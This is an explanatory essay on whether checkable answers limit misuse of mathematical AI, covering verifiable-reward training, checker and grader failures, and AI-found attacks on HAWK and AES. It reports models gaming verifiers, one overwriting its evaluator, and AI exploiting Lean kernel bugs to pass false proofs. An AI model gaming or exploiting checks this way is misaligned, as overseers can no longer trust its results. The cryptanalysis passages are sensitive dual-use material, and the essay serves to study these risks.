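# Mathematical reasoning models, dual use, and whether checkable answers limit misuse

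## The claim that checkable answers limit misuse

A mathematical reasoning model is a language model trained to work through mathematical problems step by step, writing out its working, including false starts, before it answers. A language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, having learned from a huge body of writing which continuations are likely. The working can be long. *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that one open model, QwQ-32B, used about 14,000 tokens per problem on an American competition exam.

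Mathematics suits this kind of training because so many of its problems have checkable answers, meaning that testing an answer takes much less computation than finding one. For example, a computer may take years to split a very large number into its prime factors, but it can check the result in an instant by multiplying the factors back together.

Checkable answers also make mathematical AI look safe. The argument is roughly that a bad actor could do little with an answer that anyone can check and that is only about numbers or shapes. If that's right, a developer can publish a strong mathematical model with few safeguards. Otherwise, skill at proving theorems calls for the same care as skill at writing software or planning laboratory work.

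### How an automatic check trains a model

The training method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, meaning that the reward comes from an automatic check of the answer. *The Illusion of Diversity* (Fu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical set-up. Training starts with an open model that already handles language and some reasoning, and about 17,000 mathematical problems with known answers. The model makes eight separate attempts at each problem and must put each final answer in a marked box. A small program extracts each answer and compares it with the known one. A match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, regardless of the working.

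The eight rewards then become eight scores, by the formula

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_8)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_8)}$$

where $R_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$ and std is the standard deviation. Suppose two of the eight attempts are right. Each right one scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that the tokens of the right attempts become more likely and those of the wrong attempts less likely. If only one attempt is right it scores about +2.6, so a lone success on a hard problem pulls harder than one success among many on an easy problem. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, the rewards don't differ and that problem teaches the model nothing in that round. A cap keeps any single update small. Then the next batch of problems comes up.

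Letting a model run code can improve its scores substantially. Li and colleagues let a small model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) run Python code while it worked. They used the same 1-or-0 reward, with a penalty for attempts in which every piece of code failed. The model's average over five mathematics benchmarks rose from 50.5% to 58.3%.

Because the reward depends only on the final answer, a model can earn it with unsound reasoning. In a blinded audit, Fu and colleagues found that roughly 7% of the attempts with right answers relied on unsound reasoning. The training loop is also not specific to mathematics. The check can be a compiler or a set of software tests, and the model then gets better at producing whatever passes.

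By 2025 such models were getting nearly perfect scores on competition exams. OpenAI's o4-mini, using code, scored 99.5% on that year's AIME, an American olympiad qualifier, in Li and colleagues' comparison. In late 2026 they are helping to settle the most famous open problems in mathematics. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how far the count of prime numbers can differ from its estimate. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for formal proofs, which a small program called a proof checker can verify line by line. The next day independent mathematicians reported that several checkers had accepted every step. Also on November 20, Alpöge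 and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Their solution is stronger than the one OpenAI had released in September. People still guide some of the work. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

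### Dual use, misuse and accident

In the subtitle of the piece, Williams asks whether the Riemann proof is a "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". This is very different from the idea that mathematics is the harmless part of the field. Comparing the two views requires specifying which harm is meant.

A tool or result is dual use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A program that reasons about other software is an example, because someone can use the flaws it finds either to repair the software or to break into it. Misuse is the deliberate use of a model to cause harm. An accident is harm caused by a model's mistake, such as a beam failing because an engineer trusted a wrong calculation. More accurate models cause fewer of these accidents, but accuracy does much less to prevent misuse, because the person misusing a model usually wants the answer to be right.

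NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, asks its authors to think along similar lines. Its checklist, which Fu and colleagues reproduce with their answers, lists three sources of harm. A technology may do harm when people use it as intended and it works correctly, when they use it as intended and it gives incorrect results, or when they misuse it. (The checklist counts "unintentional" misuse as well. The word is more useful when it covers only the deliberate kind.)

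### What researchers write about the risk

Two questions on that checklist are relevant to mathematical models. One is whether the paper discusses positive and negative effects on society. The other is whether it describes safeguards for releasing models or data with "a high risk for misuse". Authors answer yes, no or not applicable and add a line of justification. According to the guidelines, much research is foundational and tied to no application, but authors should point out any "direct path to any negative applications".

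Several papers on mathematical reasoning deal with this briefly. In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) built an environment in which a program invents definitions and conjectures and sends the conjectures to an automatic prover. They answered "not applicable" to both questions, saying the work has "no immediate societal impact". *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) gives the same answer on societal impact, with the justification "We do not anticipate negative societal impacts." In *Atomic Thinking of LLMs*, Kuang, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured separate mathematical skills, such as algebra and building counterexamples. They answered yes to the impacts question, but justified it only by declaring that the research has no conflicts of interest and "will not cause negative impact". The ethics statement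 of *Objects Without Morphisms* (2026), which is free text rather than a form, includes "We foresee no harmful application".

None of those four gives much of a reason, but three others do, and their reasons differ. *ToolMATH* (2026), a benchmark for models that use tools over many steps, treats safeguards as not applicable partly because its content is "math-grounded" and contains no personal data. *WirelessMathBench-XL* (2025), a benchmark on the mathematics of wireless communication, says that small and mid-sized models specialised in mathematics do not have "a high-risk misuse profile", and adds that its release includes no general-purpose frontier model. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) is the bluntest, saying that its models "pose no misuse risk" because they have no abilities beyond a narrow experimental domain.

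These answers look reasonable for what was actually released. The largest model in that last paper has about 3 billion parameters and was trained only on synthetic mathematics, and it's hard to imagine anyone doing damage with it. But the form may be influencing the answers. Its examples of risky releases are pretrained language models, image generators and scraped datasets, and authors reply that they have scraped no personal data and generate no images. Those examples wouldn't prompt a mathematician to consider whether a correct theorem could hurt someone.

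Papers that do discuss effects at length list education and research as the main benefits. *Can A Gamer Train A Mathematical Reasoning Model?* (2025) reports training a model on a single gaming graphics card and anticipates better tools for students and teachers. The main concern it raises about users is over-reliance, which is a real problem but isn't misuse. Li and colleagues also name education and academic research, then warn that the enhanced reasoning "could potentially be misused if not properly secured", but they don't say for what purpose.

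*Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025) names two misuses, generating "plausible but incorrect or misleading mathematical content" and academic dishonesty. Automatic checking could limit the first, which depends on errors that readers fail to notice. But it helps students who cheat on homework, because they need correct answers.

*Mathematical Reasoning via Self-supervised Skip-tree Training* (Rabe, Lee and colleagues, 2020) contains the oldest statement on dual use, and also the most far-sighted. The researchers trained a small model to fill in hidden parts of formal mathematical statements. Its skills were modest. When asked for a theorem's missing assumption, it included the original among its eight guesses about 41% of the time. The model couldn't have attacked anything, and the authors expected no ethical problems from direct applications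 of the methods as they stood. But they wrote that strong automated reasoning could speed up mathematics, engineering and the checking of software and hardware, and that some of the same methods, as part of a larger verification system, might be used for "finding and exploiting vulnerabilities" in other people's programs.

Fu and colleagues (November 2026) come closest to directly addressing the link between checking and safety. They expect their method to make mathematical systems more reliable because it favours answers that pass a check. But they add that "improving task correctness does not establish general safety", and that a badly specified or malicious check could reward harmful behaviour. The training loop strengthens whatever behaviour the check accepts, so whoever writes the check decides which behaviour is strengthened.

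None of these authors argues that checkable answers limit misuse in general. They vouch for a dataset, a method or a small model, usually in a sentence or two. A dozen such statements can't show how common each attitude is in the field. The general claim is a reconstruction from practice, roughly what would have to be true for "not applicable" to be the right answer for all mathematical reasoning, including models that could prove the Riemann hypothesis.

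### Four versions of the claim

At least four different arguments could support that answer, and a reader can accept one of them while rejecting the rest.

The error version of the claim is that checking catches wrong answers, so little harm comes from them. Its first premise is that AI models do harm mostly by being wrong, as when someone acts on an invented fact or a faulty sum. Its second is that in mathematics, a check easy enough to run every time comes before anyone acts on the answer. If both are true, mathematical models do little harm. The strongest form of the argument also covers some misuse, because a person who wants to pass off false mathematics as true needs an audience that can't test it, and a free proof checker shrinks that audience. The argument is weaker if common checks let many wrong answers through, and checks vary a lot in what they establish. It has a separate problem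 if people do serious harm with correct answers, because even a check that works perfectly doesn't prevent that harm.

According to the subject version, correct mathematical answers concern abstract objects and supply none of the things in the world that harm requires, such as a material, a machine or a victim. Anyone who does harm with a correct theorem must therefore have found the harmful part somewhere else. This crude form is easy to refute, since gunners have used mathematics to aim for centuries. In a better form, the argument is that mathematics can contribute to harm, but applying a theorem takes further work, often years of it, by people with other skills and with equipment that the authorities can see and control. Safeguards then belong at that later stage, and mathematicians can publish freely. A result would refute this form if someone who knew it could do damage with hardly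 any further work. A fast method for recovering the secret keys of a cipher in everyday use would qualify if an attacker could run it on an ordinary computer.

The transfer version of the claim is that skill gained on mathematics stays in mathematics, so a model that improves at mathematics becomes no more dangerous elsewhere. Its defenders can concede that some mathematics is dangerous and still think the models are mostly safe. They argue that the reward strengthens only what leads to right answers on mathematical problems, while the abilities people fear, such as breaking into computers or designing a pathogen, require other knowledge and other habits of work. The argument is strongest for models like those in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* that learned only from synthetic mathematics, because they have no other knowledge to which the new skill could apply.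 Fu and colleagues and Li and colleagues both began with general language models, which had already learned from text on many subjects. For those models, the argument holds only if the mathematical training leaves abilities outside mathematics roughly unchanged.

The transfer version of the claim can be tested by measuring a model's performance on tasks outside mathematics before and after mathematical training. Gains that spread within mathematics don't count against it. For example, Kuang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on algebra, and its score on easier problems in analysis, another field of mathematics, rose from 67.7% to 75.8%. A result from Li and colleagues is more relevant. After training on mathematics problems, their 32-billion-parameter model scored 47.5% on a set of chemistry questions, up from 40.6% for the model they started with, and in 81% of cases it used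 a chemistry software library that appeared nowhere in the training data. However, the training also taught the model to rely on code, so the gain may come more from better tool use than from mathematics, and chemistry exam questions aren't harmful tasks. Strong evidence against the transfer version would be a similar gain on tasks that matter to an attacker, in an experiment that separates the effect of the mathematics from the effect of the tools.

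The output version does not depend on what the model is like. According to this version, nobody can put a system to harmful use if it may release only checked mathematical statements. The model inside could be highly skilled at hacking or could be trying to deceive its users. Neither the hacking nor the deception would reach anyone outside the system, because the proof checker accepts only valid proofs of formal statements, and a valid proof contains no working exploit and no message to a reader. This is the most ambitious of the four arguments and the only one that specifies what an engineer should build. The Riemann release, a formal statement with a machine-checked proof and no ordinary paper in English, illustrates what such a system would produce.

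Two kinds of evidence would count against the output version. The first is a leak, in which the choice of statement or the arbitrary details of a long proof carry information that the checker doesn't test for. Seventeen million lines leave plenty of room for this, though a system could withhold the proof and publish only the statement and the checker's verdict. The second is a true statement that is dangerous in itself. The checker passes every statement that can be proved, so the output version works only if the subject version is also right or a second check limits which questions people may ask.

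## What checking a mathematical answer establishes

The error version of the claim assumes that checking catches wrong answers, and in the simplest cases it always does. For example, someone factoring 8,051 by hand could divide by each prime in turn and would get no exact result until the twenty-third prime, 83. Checking the answer takes one multiplication, 83 × 97 = 8,051, and the checker doesn't need to trust the person or model that found the factors. But the multiplication establishes only that the product is 8,051. Confirming that 83 and 97 are prime requires a separate check.

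Now suppose 8,051 is the public number in an RSA key. RSA is a widely used system for encryption and digital signatures. The owner of a key multiplies two secret primes and publishes the product, which usually has 600 digits or more, but the arithmetic is the same for small numbers. Anyone who knows that the factors of 8,051 are 83 and 97 can subtract 1 from each and compute 82 × 96 = 7,872. If the other published part of the key is 5, the secret part is the number $d$ for which $5d$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7,872. That number is 3,149, and it decrypts every message encrypted with the owner's public key. A student with 8,051 on a homework sheet and a thief who copied it from someone's key would both check the factors by multiplying them, and both could be equally confident in the result.

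Few mathematical answers are this easy to check, and the available methods differ a lot in what a pass guarantees.

### Matching a known answer

The method that takes the least work compares a model's final answer with one that somebody already has. A pass means that the two agree under the program's rules for what counts as equal. These rules are crude, and a program may reject "0.5" when the known answer is written "1/2". *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, found that answer matching fails mostly by being too strict. On mathematics, at least 99% of the answers that such programs accept are right, but on average they accept only 86% to 93% of the right ones. In one audit, four set-ups of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the known answer. Checkers can also be too lenient.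 One set-up passed answers that were off by one whenever the known answer was 10,000 or more.

A matching answer also doesn't show how the model reached it. The audit by Fu and colleagues found unsound reasoning in about 7% of attempts with right answers, which is a low estimate. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites a manual analysis of 455 problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad. When OpenAI's o1 gave the right final answer, its whole solution was correct only 12.5% of the time, and for DeepSeek R1 the figure was 0%. Both models are now old, and the problems were hard enough that guessing the right answer was much easier than proving it. Bad reasoning doesn't matter to someone who needs only the number, but it might matter a lot to someone who reuses the method on another problem.

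The bigger limitation is that this check requires knowing the answer in advance. It works for training and exams, but it can't help most people who ask a model a question, because they don't already know the answer.

### Recomputing a counterexample

A single exception disproves a claim that something always holds, and exceptions are often easy to test. The Jacobian conjecture, for example, is that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse whenever the determinant of its matrix of partial derivatives is a nonzero constant. In 2026 a counterexample disproved it in higher dimensions. Checking a counterexample means confirming that the determinant is a nonzero constant and that the map sends two different points to the same place, which no invertible map does. This takes only routine algebra, and a counterexample that passes is about as conclusive as any result in mathematics.

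A counterexample refutes only the statement as written, and mathematicians often leave out conditions that seem too obvious to mention. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a public collection of 7,559 problem statements in Lean, gives the example of a question by Paul Erdős about powers dividing the values of a polynomial. Contributors who tried to formalize it found that it needed several extra conditions, including that a certain number is not a power of two. A counterexample to the original wording might have exposed only the missing conditions. The Jacobian counterexample avoided this doubt because the collection already contained a formal statement of the conjecture, and a formal proof confirmed that the counterexample refutes that statement.

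### Running a program

When the answer is a program, the usual check is to run it on a set of inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. Passing guarantees correct behaviour only on those inputs. According to Gupta and Joshi, the original tests of one popular coding benchmark accept 15.3% of sample programs that a larger set of tests rejects, although inspection showed that only about half of those programs were really wrong. In another study, for 28.5% of the sampled tasks, an attacker who could keep trying found a repair that passed the tests but was already known to be incorrect.

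Models find such gaps without anyone asking them to. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models puzzles that required them to work out a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". The checker tested only whether the submitted rule gave the right direction for each train in the puzzle. GPT-5 and Olmo3, both trained with verifiable rewards, sometimes submitted a list of the individual trains and their directions instead of a rule, and the list passed. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which had no such training, didn't do this. Such a list can't predict the direction of a new train, so passing the check didn't show that a model had found the general rule.

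Gupta and Joshi collect some cruder cases. In one experiment, a small model could overwrite the program that evaluated it. By the end, 99.9% of its attempts exploited this and only 1.2% solved the problem.

Whether a checker's errors do this kind of damage depends less on how often they occur than on whether a model can cause them. Let $\rho^+$ be the chance that a wrong answer passes and $\rho^-$ the chance that a right answer fails. If these errors are random, right answers still earn more on average than wrong ones, by

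$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

If a checker gives the wrong verdict 40% of the time, right answers pass 60% of the time, wrong ones pass 40% of the time, and $J$ is 0.2. That signal is weak, but with many attempts it can still be enough to train a model. One model trained with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions reached 72.0% on a standard mathematics test, against 75.9% with correct rewards, though another model collapsed at 30%. An error with a trigger can do more damage. When researchers rigged a checker to pass any response containing the word "python", the trained model learned to write "python" and got 0.6% of its problems right, against 85.6% with the clean checker.

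A check's error rate on ordinary answers is a poor guide to how reliable it will be against a model trained to pass it or a person looking for a way to get past it.

### Formal proof

Lean's built-in proof checker, the kernel, takes in a theorem and its proof, both written in formal language. If the proof passes, it is guaranteed to establish the formal statement from a few accepted axioms, regardless of its length or who or what wrote it. Running the kernel takes little computation. Most of the effort goes into writing the proof, although AI has sharply reduced that effort.

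Formal proof catches errors that readers miss. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) describes how several AI models independently reviewed the paper's arguments before GPT-5.6-Sol formalized them. On the second day, the formalization exposed gaps that none of the reviews had found, and the model repaired them. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes a case in which the researchers had a proof draft from ChatGPT and a finished formal proof from Aristotle, a theorem-proving system made by the company Harmonic, before they noticed that a key step in the draft was wrong. They had to translate the formal proof back into ordinary language to find out that Aristotle had replaced the faulty step with one that worked. The formal check had correctly verified the theorem and Aristotle's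 argument, but not the argument the researchers had read.

The weak point is usually the statement. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) warns that Lean offers no guarantee against false statements written by its users or by AI tools. A formal statement can look right and mean something else, partly because of Lean's conventions. For whole numbers that can't be negative, Lean computes 2 − 3 as 0, and it defines division by zero to give 0. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic tests for such problems over five widely used sets of Lean problems and their variants. The tests raised 4,833 warnings, of which 398 came with a machine-checked demonstration that the statement was defective. (The sets overlap, so these counts aren't error rates.)

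One of the defects they describe shows how a valid proof can be worthless. A problem concerned the smallest period of a repeating word, and its formal version assumed that no smaller number was also a period. Every word trivially has period 0, so the assumption was impossible to satisfy, and any conclusion follows from an impossible assumption. A prover could "solve" the problem in a line or two without doing the intended mathematics, and the kernel would correctly accept the proof.

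AI review doesn't reliably catch wrongly stated goals. *AI4SLT* (2026), about a large Lean library for the theory of machine learning, calls a successful proof of a wrongly stated goal the most dangerous failure encountered in the project. Three wrong statements survived several rounds of the AI's own review. The AI kept failing to prove them and proposed ever larger rewrites, until a human built explicit counterexamples. It can also be unclear whether a statement is right. When Aristotle solved Erdős Problem 728 in January 2026, the published question was vague, and according to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) it was at first unclear whether the formal proof had settled the version Erdős intended.

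*Formal Conjectures* describes several defences against wrong statements. People who know both Lean and the mathematics review each statement, short proofs test that new definitions behave as expected, and automatic provers try to prove or disprove every statement. An unexpectedly easy proof suggests that the statement may be wrong. The project has corrected 291 wrong statements in this way, which is some evidence that the process works, but statements that nobody has examined as closely may still contain errors.

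### Flaws in the proof checker

The other weak point is the checker itself. If a flaw in it lets someone prove a contradiction, they can prove anything. For years this was mostly a theoretical worry. An early sign of trouble was a bug in older versions of Lean that could report success for a proof the kernel had never properly checked. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that at least three proofs credited to the AI system DeepSeek-Prover-V2 passed this way.

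Several such flaws came to light in the summer of 2026. On July 22 Lean (2026) released a fix for a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Three days later a repository appeared with a purported disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if one repeatedly halves it when it is even, and triples it and adds one when it is odd. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker meant to catch mistakes in the kernel. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576* explains that the proof exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each program. The nanoda bug had already been reported and fixed, and Ramana Kumar, who discovered the Lean bug, couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the report.

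Kiran Gopinathan identified the exploit on July 28, and Lean's developers released a fix the same day. A security notice from Openwall (2026) quotes Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator: "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels." In September the developers blocked three more ways to prove a contradiction, all found by OpenAI's internal models.

Fermat's Last Theorem had both a real formal proof and a fake one that September. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how security researchers got Lean to accept a few nonsensical lines as a proof of the theorem, using a flaw in a function outside the kernel that cuts up pieces of text. An unpatched version of Lean would have accepted both proofs, but the real one was checked more carefully. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that the real proof uses only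 Lean's three standard axioms, and that a separate program confirmed that its statement matches the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library.

These bugs are less alarming for ordinary users than they sound. The September kernel flaws, for instance, needed a deliberately constructed input, so a mathematician checking an honest proof was very unlikely to trigger one. A proof checker protects well against mistakes, and somewhat less well against an author who is trying to cheat. A model trained to get proofs accepted is harder to classify. It has no intention to deceive in the ordinary sense, but training may push it towards the loopholes a cheating author would use.

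### Review by experts and by models

Most mathematics is still written in ordinary language and checked by a human reader. A pass means that the reader found no serious error. Expert readers are slow and expensive, but they can judge things that proof-checking software doesn't test, including whether the theorem is the one people cared about. The obvious way to save money is to have a language model read the proofs instead.

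*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, from October 2026, tested how well language models grade proofs. The researchers took reference solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planted errors in them, mostly logical gaps and misapplied theorems. Two experts graded each of the resulting 48 solutions, a few of which had no errors, from 0 to 7. Twenty models, counting different versions of the same model separately, then graded the solutions using the reference solution and a marking scheme. Most also graded them given only the problem and the solution to be graded.

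The main measure of agreement was the quadratic weighted kappa. To compute it, one takes the difference between two graders' marks for each solution, squares it, and averages the squares over all the solutions. If $D$ is this average, and $D_0$ is what the average would be if the two graders' marks were paired at random, then

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{D}{D_0}.$$

Perfect agreement scores 1, and agreement no better than chance scores 0. Because the differences are squared, confusing a worthless solution with a perfect one counts 49 times as much as a one-point error.

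The experts' agreement with each other scored 0.76. With standard methods, no model reached 0.70, a common minimum for automatic scoring in education, even with the reference solution and marking scheme. Without them, the best score was 0.53. The experts gave exactly the same grade 58% of the time, while GPT-5, with the reference solution, matched the human grade about 29% of the time. With the reference solution, eighteen of the twenty models gave grades that were too high on average, GPT-5 by about one point and GPT-4o by about three. One version of DeepSeek-V3.2 gave about 2.1 points too many with the reference solution but 2.8 too few without it.

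A more elaborate method, in which the model argues for each possible grade and then judges the arguments, raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with the experts from 0.45 to 0.63. But it needs a reference solution, which a new theorem doesn't have. The sample covers only six underlying problems and none of the strongest models of late 2026, which may well be better graders. Still, grading was least reliable without a reference solution, which is the setting that matters most for new mathematics.

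AI reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more of them helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading models acting as judges provide about as much information as two independent votes. Models can also be very easy to fool. Some approved a response that consisted of a single colon, and when researchers trained a model against a judge with this kind of weakness, 94% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

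### Correct and harmless

For honest users, the error version of the claim is partly right. If somebody runs an easy, exact check, a wrong answer does little damage. For example, an engineer who puts a solution back into the original equation will notice if it doesn't fit. But the check has to cover what the user is relying on, which might be the method or the wording of a theorem and not only the final number. When no exact check is available, people may ask another model, but its approval gives little assurance that the answer is right.

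The argument also covers people who pass off false mathematics as true, and it is probably right about them most of the time. But the Collatz repository stood for three days with the approval of two checkers, and such approval makes a false proof more convincing.

Being able to check answers does not protect the owner of an RSA key. If a model factored such keys correctly only once in a hundred attempts, an honest user who asked once and trusted the answer would nearly always be wrong, and a developer might reasonably call the model useless. But a thief would ask 300 times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one is right is $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95%. The thief doesn't need to trust the model, because 300 multiplications, one for each answer, will show which are correct.

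If an equally unreliable model gives someone 300 sets of instructions for making a poison, testing even one of them takes materials, time and some personal risk. The model's errors therefore help protect the intended victims, but that protection disappears when answers are easy to check.

Most of the failures described above also matter little to the thief. A formal statement may not match what its author meant, but a number that decrypts the stolen messages is what the thief wanted. If the check sometimes rejects a correct answer, the thief only needs a few more attempts.

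## Code-breaking as harmful mathematics

In *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940), the English mathematician G. H. Hardy defended pure mathematics partly by arguing that it was harmless. He conceded that armies used ballistics and aerodynamics, but thought these too dull to count as real mathematics. Hardy wrote that nobody had yet found "any warlike purpose" for number theory, his own field, and he thought it unlikely that anyone would for many years. His argument is an early example of the subject version of the claim.

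Hardy's prediction held for about 37 years, until Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented RSA in 1977. RSA is an encryption system that relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Banks, armies and websites came to depend on it and on similar systems. Until 1996, US export rules classed strong encryption products as munitions. Someone who discovered a fast way to factor large numbers today would have a beautiful result in number theory and could also read other people's messages.

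### How hard problems protect secrets

A cipher scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In a symmetric cipher, such as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the sender and receiver share one secret key. AES-128 has $2^{128}$ possible keys, and a computer that tried a billion every second would need about $10^{22}$ years to try them all. A serious attacker therefore looks for a pattern in the scrambling that can be used to find the key in fewer steps.

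In public-key systems such as RSA, anyone can encrypt a message with the owner's public key, but only the matching secret key decrypts it. For a digital signature, the owner computes a number from the message and the secret key, and anyone can check that number with the public key. Browsers use signatures to confirm that a website is genuine. In principle, anyone can work out the secret key from the public one, as in the 8,051 example, so only the amount of computation required protects the owner.

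Nobody has proved that this computation has to be long. Cryptographers spend years looking for a quick method, and if they keep failing, they start to trust the problem. They express that trust in bits, so a system has 64 bits of security if the best known attack takes about $2^{64}$ operations. A new mathematical idea can suddenly lower that number for everyone who uses the system.

A mathematical break in a cryptographic design does more damage than an ordinary software bug, which affects one program until its makers fix it. Fluri, Shafran and colleagues (2026) point out in *CryptanalysisBench* that a break undermines every system that uses the design and may expose past messages. Replacing the design can take years, they add, because it is built into hardware and standards. Spies can also record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it if a method is found later. Martin (2026) reports in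 *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that officials worry about data that could still do damage if decrypted ten years from now.

### The attack on HAWK

A large enough quantum computer, a machine that computes with quantum states, could factor RSA numbers quickly. Nobody has built one, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been choosing replacements that should resist it, known as post-quantum cryptography. In 2022 NIST asked for more post-quantum signature schemes. One of the entries, HAWK, reached the third round after two years of expert review.

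In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found. HAWK uses a lattice, which is an endlessly repeating grid of points. Claude also wrote an explanation, *Summary of the HAWK attack*, which the cryptographer Matthew Green posted with a warning that it might contain errors. The summary compares a lattice to the corners of a tiled floor, but in hundreds of dimensions. The same grid can be described with short, tidy directions or with long, messy ones, and finding the tidy ones from the messy ones is believed to be very hard.

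A toy version with whole numbers shows the problem. Take a secret key $B$ and compute the public key $Q$ by multiplying $B$ by its mirror image:

$$B=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\1&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad Q=B^{\mathsf T}B=\begin{pmatrix}2&5\\5&13\end{pmatrix}.$$

The public key gives the squared lengths of the two columns of $B$, which are 2 and 13, and a third number, 5, that fixes the angle between them. To forge signatures, an attacker needs any two whole-number columns with the same lengths and angle. These are easy to find here, because 2 can only be 1² + 1² and 13 can only be 2² + 3², which leaves a handful of combinations to try. In HAWK, each of the four entries is a polynomial with at least 256 coefficients, so trying combinations is hopeless.

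Researchers already had some reason to think a shortcut might exist. Van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK*, showed that anyone who knew an extra symmetry of the lattice could recover the key much faster, cutting the bits of security by about half. But they didn't settle whether an attacker could find such a symmetry in HAWK.

Mythos found one. Straznickas and Weis, in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, explain how the attack works. It starts with a simple operation, written $\tau$, that replaces $x$ with $-x$ in every polynomial and so flips the sign of the odd powers. The attacker wants to know how this operation changes the secret key, which the matrix

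$$V = B^{-1}\,\tau(B)$$

records. Computing $V$ directly would require the secret key. However, $V$ also satisfies a set of linear equations whose coefficients come only from the public key. The whole-number solutions of those equations form a new lattice, which in the smallest version of HAWK has 256 dimensions instead of the original 512, and $V$ is one of its shortest vectors. The attacker searches this lattice for its 258 shortest vectors and keeps the two that pass an odd-or-even test, $V$ and $-V$. These supply the symmetry that van Gent and Pulles needed, and their method then produces a working key.

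Nearly all the work is in the search for short vectors. A common estimate of its cost is $2^{0.292\beta}$ operations, where $\beta$ is the number of dimensions in which the search has to run. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the best earlier attack needed $\beta = 211$, and the new one needs 129. The estimate therefore falls from about $2^{62}$ to $2^{38}$. (Anthropic's announcement gives the old cost as $2^{64}$.)

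At a billion operations a second, $2^{64}$ operations would take about 585 years and $2^{38}$ would take under five minutes. The real steps take longer than that, and Straznickas and Weis needed a few hours on a 96-core server to recover a key. They recovered two keys made with HAWK's official software, which then accepted signatures made with the recovered keys.

HAWK-256 exists only as a target for researchers. The designers proposed larger versions for real use, and nobody can break those in practice. The estimated work needed to break HAWK-512 fell from $2^{150}$ to at most $2^{108}$ basic logic operations, which would still take about $10^{16}$ years at a billion operations a second. A less rigorous estimate is about $2^{81}$ operations. Doubling the size of the keys would restore the lost security, but small keys were one of the main reasons to choose HAWK.

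Anthropic reports that finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in computing. The person in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly helped with project management, such as suggesting how the model could keep track of ideas. Several copies of Mythos read the literature, ran experiments and exchanged messages. One copy dismissed the key idea as infeasible before another found a way to make it work.

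Much of the attack consists of existing tools, including the work of van Gent and Pulles and a method for searching lattices that Léo Ducas published a few years earlier. That makes the result less impressive as pure mathematics but more worrying as a sign of what might follow, because published papers probably contain many other tools that nobody has yet combined. Few people have both the knowledge and the time to combine them. With a strong enough model, money can now make up for some of the missing expertise, and $100,000 isn't a large sum for a government or a successful criminal group. To produce this attack, they would also have needed access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public.

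### The attack on seven-round AES

Anthropic's other July result concerns AES, which encrypts a large share of the world's data. AES-128 applies the same scrambling procedure ten times, in passes called rounds. Cryptographers often attack versions with fewer rounds to gauge the full cipher's safety margin. Mythos improved the best attack on the seven-round version.

The new attack improves on one from 2013 that uses an older technique called meet-in-the-middle. The attacker computes forward from the original message and backward from the encrypted one, then looks for a match between the two results, using a huge table prepared in advance. At one stage the attacker doesn't know the value of one byte, so the old method had to try all 256 possible values and look each one up.

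Mythos eliminated those guesses by finding a fingerprint that is the same for all 256 values. In a simpler case, suppose somebody adds the same unknown number to each entry of the list 3, 7, 12. Comparing the result with a stored copy would mean trying every possible number, but the gaps between the entries are still 4 and 5, so storing the gaps makes a single comparison enough. The real fingerprint, which Mythos named the Möbius Bridge, similarly stays the same under a more complicated change. It takes longer to compute than the old one, but other improvements made up for much of that, and the new attack is 200 to 800 times faster overall, depending on the measure.

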